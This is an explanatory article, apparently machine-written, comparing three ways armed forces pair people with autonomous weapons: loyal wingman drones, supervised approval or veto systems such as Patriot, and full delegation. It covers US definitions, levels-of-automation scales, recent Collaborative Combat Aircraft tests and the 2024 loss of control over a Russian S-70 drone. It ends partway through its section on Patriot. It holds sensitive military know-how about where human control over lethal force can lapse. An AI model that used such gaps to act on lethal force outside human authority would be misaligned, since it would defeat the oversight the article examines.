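# Pairing people with autonomous weapons: the loyal wingman, the supervised partner and full delegation compared

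## How an attack is divided between people and machines

In military use, human-machine teaming means that people carry out a task together with machines that can do part of it without further instruction. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes it as a relationship with four elements: the people, the machines, the interactions between them, and the displays and controls they use to interact. The machine may be an aircraft, a boat, a ground vehicle, a missile or software alone. In an attack, the arrangement also determines how much of the decision to use force stays with a person.

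Armed forces pair people with autonomous weapons in three main ways. A *loyal wingman* is an uncrewed vehicle that moves by itself and carries out tasks given by a person in the same fight, usually a fighter pilot. A *supervised partner* either proposes each attack for a person to approve or carries out attacks that a person can stop. Under *full delegation*, people set the area, time, types of target and other limits, and machines choose and attack targets within those limits.

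People often confuse the three arrangements, partly because they use "autonomous" both for a machine that steers itself and for one that chooses what to destroy. Many aircraft can steer themselves but don't choose targets. Looking at who or what carries out each step of a single attack helps to tell the arrangements apart.

### The steps of an attack

An *engagement* is one attack on one target. It has five steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, identify, decide, fire and assess the result. The target might be, for example, a mobile missile launcher parked under trees.

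The first step in an attack is to find the target. A person can do this by watching video, but software can search radar returns and images for hours without tiring, and can turn a sensor towards a possible target. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) describes a fictional patrol in which an MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, reorders its own sensor tasks when hostile ships appear, and a human mission commander decides whether the sighting should lead to a strike.

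The next step is to identify the shape under the trees as a launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry, and to establish whose it is. Software can match the shape against patterns and label it with a degree of confidence. A person can check that label against information the sensor did not record, such as a report that friendly troops moved into that wood an hour ago.

The decision to attack a launcher involves two acts that are easily confused. One is selecting the launcher as the target from everything in view. The other is authorising force against it, which includes weighing the harm to anyone nearby. The two acts can be split between a machine and a person, as when software ranks the launcher first on a list of targets and a commander then approves the strike. A machine can also perform both, provided that people have already turned the decision into conditions it can test, such as a certain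 kind of radar signal detected inside a set area before a set hour.

Firing covers the moment of launch, the release and the flight to the target. Homing missiles have long steered themselves. In another of Visser's invented cases, two F-35A pilots lose most contact with headquarters on the way to a strike. They weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk of collateral damage, decide to go on with the attack, and release cruise missiles that then refine their own approach and aim-point.

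The last step is to assess whether the launcher still works, what else the weapon hit, and whether to attack again. A weapon that destroys itself on impact cannot observe the result, so another sensor has to. This step deserves more attention than it gets, because if a machine is allowed to classify its first shot as a miss and fire again, one human decision can produce several shots.

The human part of an attack is often divided among several people. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguishes between the operator who controls a vehicle and its sensors, the team leader who plans for several vehicles, and the mission commander who judges the whole situation. Software can take over work from any of them.

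A machine can do a great deal in an attack without choosing the target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, lists functions that a machine may perform while a person still counts as having selected the target. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must still decide which targets to attack.

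### Four questions for telling the models apart

The models differ in who picks the target, who authorises the attack, who can stop it, and what the machine does after a *lost link*, when jamming, distance or a fault cuts its communication with the person directing it. The supervised partner has two rows, one for *approval*, where the machine fires only after a person agrees, and one for *veto*, where it fires unless a person stops it.

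| Model | Who picks the target | Who authorises the attack | Who can stop it | After a lost link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | Usually the pilot, often from the machine's own detections | Usually the pilot or mission commander | The pilot, while the link holds | Usually follows a preset plan, such as a return to base, and starts no new attack |
| Supervised partner, approval | The machine proposes, a person accepts or refuses | A person, each time | A person, by withholding consent | Cannot start a new attack, but may finish one that a person has approved |
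| Supervised partner, veto | The machine | A person, in advance, by switching the system on | A person, if there is time | May go on firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it cease |
| Full delegation | The machine, within set limits | A commander, in advance, for the whole task | Often nobody after launch | Carries on within its limits |

As the last column shows, approval and veto systems differ when the link is down and the operator's answer cannot get through. Under approval a missing answer counts as a refusal, while under veto it counts as consent. An enemy who jams the link therefore stops an approval system from opening new attacks, but removes the only human check on a veto system.

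Designers can lessen this. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, and without a link it can only break off. But losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop if it can still stay within those limits.

Three weapons in recent use can all keep working after losing their data link, but only one, the Russian V2U, reportedly does so without a person first choosing what it will hit. According to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, could pursue a selected target even after the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone strikes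 on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and prioritise targets after losing the signal. The V2U, a munition deployed in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is on the opposing side in the war.

From top to bottom, the table's rows for approval, veto and delegation give the machine roughly increasing freedom, since those terms specify who holds authority over force. "Wingman" describes a working relationship between a person and a machine in the same fight. As the Atlantic Council describes the concept, a pilot controls the tasking of a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft, which may jam, scout, strike or draw fire as decoys. The description does not specify who authorises a missile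 launch, and a decoy might not carry a missile. The wingman's row therefore records the usual practice, which could change without the aircraft ceasing to be a wingman.

In Visser's main case, F-35A fighters are hunting enemy air defences alongside MQ-28A Ghost Bats, which are uncrewed jets, when a new radar threat appears. The Ghost Bats' software recommends a different formation and a different use of sensors. The mission commander checks the recommendation against the plan and delegates small manoeuvres to the aircraft, but keeps authority over lethal force. The case is hypothetical, and Visser is arguing that a human should stay the ultimate decision-maker, so it is evidence of how one officer thinks the pairing should work.

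An uncrewed jet can pass through approval, veto and full delegation in one afternoon and remain a wingman throughout. On the way in, the pilot approves each shot. When missiles come at the formation too fast for that, the pilot switches the uncrewed jets' defensive weapons to veto, so they fire unless the pilot stops them. Later the pilot sends one jet ahead into a stretch of sea, with permission to attack any warship of a given type for the next twenty minutes. The American directive allows for such changes, since it covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

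### The American definitions

The US terms are used well outside the Pentagon. Just Security notes their role in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. The terms may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Three definitions in the 2023 text matter for the comparison.

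A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon*, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Approval corresponds to the semi-autonomous weapon, veto to the operator-supervised one, and full delegation to the autonomous weapon, with or without a supervisor. Supervised weapons are a subtype of autonomous weapons, so a system under a person's veto is already autonomous in American terms, however closely that person watches. The loyal wingman has no category of its own. Its class depends on how its weapons work, and if it carries none, the directive does not apply to it. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts remotely operated armed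 drones as semi-autonomous weapons.

The fit is inexact in two places, and one is the word "selected". A machine may find a vehicle, label it and point it out to the operator, but if the operator then agrees to the attack, the operator has selected the target under the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The table's first two questions therefore become one. That definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much the operator must know.

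The other is the "specific target group", which the Department of Defense defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. Sending a drone against a particular tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, while sending it against any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous. Just Security tests the boundary with a swarm (a group of uncrewed vehicles that divide tasks among themselves) which a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The department's text doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one and still count as attacking the group a person chose. This looks like a serious gap, since tanks under threat can be expected to scatter.

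A weapon's technical ability limits how autonomous it can be, but within that limit its category can also depend on how people use it. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will meet only the targets the operator selected. The same missile, fired into a crowded area on the chance of finding something, would be hard to call semi-autonomous. Just Security gives a similar example, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can run a whole attack by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target.

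Academic writers more often say that a person is *in the loop* if each attack needs that person's consent, *on the loop* if the person watches and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if the machine attacks without consent or supervision. The first two match approval and veto, and the third is full delegation without a supervisor.

In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that US policy at the time required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, said he was wrong. The 2023 directive does not contain such a rule either. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before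 launch by setting limits. This differs from *meaningful human control*, a proposed standard under which people must understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for its use.

### Levels of automation, and the objection to them

Engineers had a finer scale decades before the Pentagon had a policy. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who work underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. In the form that later writers usually quote, the scale runs as follows:

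1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
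9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

Requiring a person's approval for an attack is level 5, allowing a person to veto it is level 6, and full delegation begins at level 7. The loyal wingman has no assigned level. From level 7 up, the levels differ mostly in what the person learns afterwards, which for a weapon means assessing the attack.

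A single number also cannot describe a homing missile, where a person makes the whole decision and a machine does all the steering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by giving a separate level of automation to each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages closely match the steps of an attack. Finding the launcher is acquisition, identifying it is analysis, deciding whether to attack is the choice of action, and firing carries it out. Assessment starts the cycle again with new information. The homing missile then has a low level of automation at the third stage and a high level at the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so moving a step to a machine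 alters the steps that people keep.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to give up such scales. Its task force had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had paid for, and found them unhelpful for design and even counter-productive. The board argued that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle could work at one level for a whole mission, when in practice some functions need a person while others run by themselves, and the division shifts from one phase to the next. Programmes that treated the levels as a roadmap, the board said, ended up with brittle designs and needed extra people to fill the gaps. A number on a scale also leaves out the labour behind each flight. The board reported that demand for drone patrols had outgrown what designers had planned for, and that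 it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol.

The board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers state which functions go to the person and which to the computer, by mission phase and rank of user, and explain the trade-offs of each choice. For example, a design that performs best in expected conditions may perform poorly when something unexpected happens.

The objection is convincing against labelling a whole weapon "level 6", but weaker against the scale's original purpose. By the board's own account, Sheridan meant the levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission, and later readers treated them as successive goals. The four-stage version already allows different functions to have different levels.

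Specialists still disagree about how much the models explain. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that the models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the approach against criticism of its use in design.

Still, new scales keep appearing. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose five levels for military AI, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations up to systems that direct themselves in complex surroundings. They allow the levels to be adjusted for mission and risk, which answers part of the board's complaint. Their fourth level, where the machine selects and acts within defined missions, is close to full delegation. At that level, they write, human authority is "upstream", in the design of the system and the authorisation to use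 it.

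## The loyal wingman: directing an uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit

A fighter pilot must direct a loyal wingman while flying another aircraft. The best-documented attempt at this is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which began with two uncrewed jets, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Air Force has ordered both into production and is dropping the "Y", which marks a prototype, from their names. It intends to field about 1,000 CCAs in several batches, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). Air Force Times reported that it requested $2.37 billion for the programme in 2027.

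The first CCAs are mainly for air-to-air combat, so this section traces how the system handles an order to find another aircraft and shoot it down.

### From the pilot's display to the drone

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA, through a mock mission over a test range in Nevada. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, the pilot entered commands on a tablet in the cockpit, an extra computing module let the F-22 handle the new software, and two radios, one in each aircraft, carried the messages.

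The pilot sends the uncrewed aircraft directives, such as an order to patrol a stretch of sky or close on a radar contact, but does not steer it. Anduril did not design its YFQ-44A for remote piloting, the company's Jason Levin said in a statement that Janes reported. The aircraft flies a mission plan by itself and handles its own throttle and flight controls.

Two layers of software on the drone turn the directive into movement. The upper layer, called mission autonomy, decides how to carry it out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit for CCAs, called this layer "essentially the pilot in the seat". The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft flying safely. If a pilot ordered a patrol to the north, the mission software would choose the route and manoeuvres,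 and the flight software would keep the aircraft steady while it flew them.

The two layers can come from different companies. According to the U.S. Air Force, RTX Collins supplies mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A, both under a common architecture set by the government. In early 2026 a YFQ-44A flew a set of test points under Shield AI's Hivemind program, switched in the air to Anduril's own Lattice, and flew the same points again. Anduril credited the common architecture for the quick integration, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). The Air Force can therefore change software suppliers without changing aircraft, but a pilot who has learned how one program responds to an order may have to learn another.

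The drone then has to report back in a form that a busy pilot can take in at a glance. Even if it follows the directive perfectly, the pilot needs to know that it received the directive, what it is doing in response and what its sensors have found.

### Who launches the aircraft, and who takes over

Someone other than the fighter pilot starts the drone's engine and gets it into the air. In April 2026, airmen of the Experimental Operations Unit ran a series of YFQ-44A flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*, they used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and takeoff, give the aircraft tasks in flight and collect its data afterwards. Janes reported that the aircraft had flown in from Anduril's test site and that the unit then did its own checks, weapons loading, launches and recoveries.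 The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) presented the event as a chance for the aircraft's future users to work out procedures early.

Levin described the person watching a YFQ-44A as "on the loop" but not in it, and the Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous". Both terms refer here to how the aircraft flies, not to who makes decisions about its weapons.

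Someone on the ground controls the uncrewed aircraft first, then has to hand it over to a fighter pilot in the air, who usually hands it back for landing. At each handover both people must know who is in charge. Otherwise they may send conflicting orders, or each may assume the other is watching the aircraft.

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat is the clearest public example of how this can work. In a December 2025 test, by Boeing's account, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar surveillance aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. An F/A-18F fighter flew in formation with the drone and found and tracked the target. The three aircraft shared the data, and the MQ-28 moved into position. The operator on the E-7A, rather than the fighter's crew, had the authority to approve the shot and did so.

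That division has practical advantages, because an operator in the back of a surveillance aircraft does not have to fly a fighter at the same time and sees more of the surrounding airspace. But it also makes the pair depend on another aircraft and another data link, and surveillance aircraft are large targets.

### The separate permission to fire

An order to chase an aircraft is separate from an order to shoot it down, and the first missile launch from a CCA, in July 2026, shows the two in sequence. A YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and its software received a track, a running record of a target's position and movement. An operator then ordered the drone to attack, and it fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes this account from Anduril's Mark Shushnar, who referred to "an operator"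 rather than a fighter pilot.

The target was virtual. The Aviationist judged from the coloured bands on the missile's body that it carried a live warhead, but an Air Force spokesperson told Military Times that it was inert, and the spokesperson is the more reliable source. The test therefore showed that an operator's order could reach a drone beyond line of sight and make it release a weapon, but not that the missile would have hit a target.

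Two other countries had already fired at real targets. Late in 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma, a jet drone that resembles a fighter, launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone. The MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 in the test with the E-7A and hit an Australian-made Phoenix target drone. Both firings gave stronger evidence than the American one that an uncrewed jet can finish an air-to-air attack, but they gave much less evidence about whether a fighter pilot can run that attack while flying.

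*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force's release on the July launch, states that the "decision to release any weapon system remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said the tests showed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

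The two statements are compatible if a person picks the target and the software then handles the aiming, timing and release, as happened in July. But "pilot-defined parameters" could equally describe full delegation, with the drone finding its own targets inside an area the pilot has marked out. The programme's public policy rules out full delegation, but the hardware and software do not obviously prevent it, and a later policy could allow it without a new aircraft.

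The Air Force also said that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This can't be literally true of an aircraft that depends on a radio link, since the link can fail. A rule that the drone must not start an attack without the link would be achievable and would preserve most of what the promise is meant to protect.

### Formation flying and actual control

Photographs of a drone beside a fighter do not show who is giving the orders. The American flights below differ mainly in who gave them, which is listed in the last column.

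| Date | Aircraft | What the software did | What a person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One F-22, one MQ-20 | Flew a mock mission | The F-22 pilot gave commands by tablet |
| February 2026 | One YFQ-42A | Carried out commands for more than four hours | A ground operator gave the commands |
| May 2026 | One F-35 on the ground, one MQ-20 in the air | Received tactical commands | A person used the parked F-35 to send them |
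| July 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Took in a target track and fired a missile | An operator ordered the attack |
| Summer 2026 | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, on flights with crewed fighters | Flew alongside the fighters | The fighter pilots did not control the drones |
| October 2026 | One F-22, one YFQ-44A | Manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks | The F-22 pilot gave high-level directives |

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October 2025. Military Times (2026) reported that the four-hour flight in February was the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission with separately supplied mission software. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) describes the commands from the parked F-35. The pilot in that test did not have to fly, so the test left out the hardest part of the job.

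The summer flights are the easiest to misread, because the fighters flew with the drones but did not control them, as *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) confirmed. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) both described true teaming as still to come. The flights still had some value, because aircraft must be able to share airspace safely before they can fight together. In late July, the Air Force described an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that also put YFQ-44As in the air with crewed fighters. It did not name the fighters, and the flights are not good evidence of cockpit control.

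In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a CCA in flight by sending directives to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback". Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported the flight as a step towards producing loyal wingmen. F-22 pilots had already directed the MQ-20 twice, the second time in February 2026 (Cenciotti, 2026, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*). The choice of fighter follows the Air Force's plan to pair CCAs with the F-22 first and eventually with its next fighter, the F-47.

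The October test was a demonstration by specialists. The Taiwanese journalist 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, listed participants including a test wing, a test and evaluation squadron, a software engineering group and the F-22 programme office. The test showed that a pilot can send an order from an F-22's cockpit to a CCA and get the intended manoeuvre. Many more flights are needed to find out how often a tired squadron pilot would send the wrong order or miss a report from the drone.

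In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCAs running Hivemind had flown together in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. This was an advance in how the machines coordinate with one another. It could help pilots a good deal, since a pilot might give one order to a group instead of a separate order to each drone, but it does not by itself show that a pilot can direct the group.

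The Air Force planned to bring CCAs into Emerald Flag in September, which would be their first large-scale exercise and a new chance to test them with crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reported that four CCAs were in their largest evaluations so far. With four drones, the Air Force could try arrangements that are impossible with one, such as one pilot directing two drones while a second pilot is ready to take over.

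General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 when it crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt. The company traced the crash to an autopilot error concerning the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flights in May after changing the software (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The error affected basic flying rather than the execution of a pilot's tactical orders, but a pilot relies on a wingman for both.

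China has many CCA programmes of its own, according to TWZ's report on the April exercise. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several types of uncrewed combat jet and the J-20S, a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter. Many Western analysts expect the second crew member to direct drones. Two months later, a Chinese air force film showed a GJ-11, an uncrewed flying wing, flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare jet. As far as is publicly known, the American programme reached roughly this stage in the summer of 2026. The film shows that the aircraft can fly near each other, but not who was directing the GJ-11.

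### How many drones a pilot can use

Michael Atwood, a General Atomics executive, tried directing a drone by tablet from a jet's cockpit. He said in 2024 that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while keeping track of where the other aircraft was and what it would do next. His company sells the drones, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works design division, said that year that a touchscreen might be the quickest way to start experimenting but might not be the final design.

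The tablet is only part of the problem. The pilot of a single-seat fighter already has to fly, watch for threats, manage sensors, talk on the radio and fire weapons alone. A drone adds work unevenly. It may need nothing for ten minutes and then need a decision on a target while a missile is coming at the pilot. Average workload would not show whether demands arrive together, which matters most.

In these flights, each aircraft directed only one or two real drones at a time. The F-22 pilots directed one. In 2025, Air Force pilots trained for combat over Florida with XQ-58A Valkyries, small jet drones made by Kratos. The Air Force Research Laboratory said an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two. That is the strongest public evidence that one pilot can direct more than one drone, although the F-15E carries a second crew member who can share the work. Boeing reported that in June 2025 an operator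 aboard an E-7A directed two MQ-28s and a simulated third. The operator did not have to fly the E-7A, so the result does not transfer to a lone fighter pilot.

Simulators allow bigger teams. Navy F-35 pilots in the Joint Simulation Environment, a high-fidelity training centre, used tablets to direct several CCAs at once and attacked targets with them, according to the State of Connecticut's *Navy F35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*. Researchers can safely test in a simulator whether pilots lose track of their own aircraft as the number of drones grows, repeating the same fight with two drones and then four. But simulated drones respond as their programmers expect, and the pilot does not feel the acceleration of a hard turn while using the touchscreen.

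Planners have assumed only a few uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, explained that the planning figure of 1,000 CCAs came from assigning two each to 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. The two-to-one ratio was a budgeting assumption, not a measured limit on how many CCAs a pilot can handle.

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame in which teams of air power experts used CCAs in a war with China over Taiwan. The players often sent the drones ahead of crewed aircraft to confuse air defences, draw fire and use up the enemy's missiles. All three writers worked for the Mitchell Institute, a research organisation linked to an association that promotes the Air Force. Even if the findings are right, they concern what commanders would want from large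 numbers of drones. The game did not test whether a pilot could direct them while flying, since the players had no aircraft to fly and had time to think about each move.

Based on these flights, it is reasonable to plan for one or two drones per pilot, or more if another crew member shares the work or the drones coordinate among themselves. A general formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct without neglecting any, requires knowing how long a drone can safely go unattended and how long each interaction takes, and these tests have not supplied either measurement.

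Sending drones ahead, as the wargame players did, also changes the pilot's job. A drone beside the fighter can wait for orders, but one fifty kilometres in front may have to deal with a threat before the pilot has understood it, so the pilot must give better instructions beforehand. The number of drones a pilot can manage therefore depends partly on how much the drones can do without asking. The easiest way to raise that number is to ask the pilot fewer questions, and a question about whether to fire takes as much attention as any other. The incentive to cut questions is therefore the main pressure on the Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every weapon release.

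### Whether the machine is a peer

The word "wingman" describes a colleague. In a pair of crewed fighters, the wingman follows the leader's orders but also warns of threats the leader has missed, questions instructions that make no sense, works out what the leader would want when the radio fails, and is accountable for their own shots. If an uncrewed jet is a peer, it should be able to do at least some of this.

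The tests so far cover the first part. In October the pilot gave directives and the drone carried them out. AI pilots have also flown dogfights against people, but dogfights test flying, not partnership. A drone can warn a pilot, since its sensors may detect a missile first. It can also refuse an order in a narrow sense, if its software rejects a manoeuvre that would break the aircraft. It has more trouble objecting to an order that is legal and flyable but unwise, because the software would need to represent the mission's purpose and detect that the order no longer served it.

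Many researchers think that machines can still be teammates, if the term is defined carefully. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on human teams to find what might apply to teams that include machines, and argued that social elements of teamwork matter there too. On this view, the pilot must understand the drone's intent, and the two must have compatible expectations about the task, even when the drone reaches the right place.

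*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2022), a review for the US Air Force's research laboratory, also described people and AI systems as teams. The committee reasoned that if a person and an AI system depend on each other to finish a job, designing each separately will miss the problems that arise between them. It argued that people should be in charge of the team, for both practical and ethical reasons. It also listed weaknesses that make AI a poor teammate in combat, among them that it tends to fail in conditions it was not trained for and lacks a model of cause and effect.

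In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the metaphor of the machine as a teammate. He argues that designers who try to build teammates tend to imitate people, and would do better to build powerful tools that leave people in control. A person can't share responsibility for an attack with a machine that has no legal or moral standing, so calling the machine a partner makes it less clear who is responsible. Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph and when.

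The camera is a helpful comparison for the July missile launch, where an operator chose the target and the machine handled the details of the shot. It is less helpful for a drone flying out of sight ahead of the pilot. A photographer has the same view as the camera, can check the picture at once and loses little if it is bad. The pilot has only the drone's reports, and may need to predict what it will do several minutes from now in circumstances that neither has encountered before.

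Despite their different vocabulary, the two camps agree that the drone should not have equal authority. They differ on what to build into the cockpit, though a pilot could use everything they propose. Shneiderman's approach favours visible controls, predictable responses and a record of what the machine did. Research on teams adds displays of the machine's intentions, and joint training for pilots and drones until the pilot knows how the machine will behave.

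Shneiderman has the better argument on authority and responsibility. A CCA cannot accept blame, and the Air Force can replace the software flying it with another company's program in mid-flight. The team researchers are more persuasive about workload. A pilot who has to supervise each drone like a tool will not have time to supervise many, and the gain from a second or third drone depends on the pilot being able to look away. But looking away safely requires evidence that the drone is predictable, and calling it a "wingman" can encourage a pilot to trust it before that evidence exists. No aircraft flown so far should be called a "peer."

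### The loss of the S-70

A human wingman who loses radio contact can still follow the plan or go home, but a Russian S-70 Okhotnik drone did neither on 5 October 2024. The S-70 is a stealthy flying wing of about 20 tonnes that Russia developed to work with the Su-57 fighter. Video from eastern Ukraine showed one aircraft approach another and apparently fire at it, and an S-70 crashed near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory.

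The drone's own escort, an Su-57, reportedly shot it down. The usual explanation is that the Russians lost control of the S-70 as it flew towards Ukrainian territory and destroyed it so that Ukraine could not capture it intact. Ukrainian commentators suggested that jamming might have cut the link, but an onboard fault would also fit the video. Russia did not publicly confirm a cause. Ukraine recovered the wreckage, which reportedly included parts of a glide bomb, so shooting down the drone only partly achieved its presumed purpose.

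If the reports are right, two safeguards failed before the escort fired. The operators could no longer direct the drone, and whatever plan it had for that situation did not turn it round. A plan to return to base works against jamming if the drone detects the lost link and can still navigate. It does not help if the fault is in the software or controls needed to fly the aircraft home. Such a fault caused the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026, although that happened near the runway.

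The escort's missile was the last means of control, and it worked because a crewed fighter was close enough to fire it. Air forces want loyal wingmen partly so they can send machines into places too dangerous for pilots. No escort will be near enough in those places to shoot down a drone that has stopped following commands.

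## The supervised partner: machines that propose or fire while a person watches

Armed forces have supervised highly automated weapons for more than forty years, mostly in missile defence, so much more is known about this arrangement than about the loyal wingman. In January 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crews can set it to fire only when they approve, or to fire unless they veto. Software that recommends targets for air strikes is newer. It requires its user's approval, and the user looks at maps and imagery instead of a radar track.

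### Approval and veto at a missile crew's console

In both of Patriot's modes, the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, and the operator sees a symbol on a screen. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. The operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

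An operator who freezes, or is still working out what a symbol represents, has the same effect as a lost link. Hesitation under approval may let an enemy missile kill the people the battery is defending, while hesitation under veto may let the battery kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

The operator has little information besides the computer's own label. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a display crowded with defended areas, weapon control areas, masked terrain and predicted intercept points. They also mention false targets, which the simulators did not train operators to handle. An operator who doubts a label can check whether the object answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, query the system about its classification, or contact headquarters for a wider view of the airspace. These checks take time, and one crew in 2003 had about a minute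 to make them.

Ballistic missiles are the main reason for having a veto mode. Hawley judges that engaging one is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. But Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence one part of the process and leave the rest to the computer.

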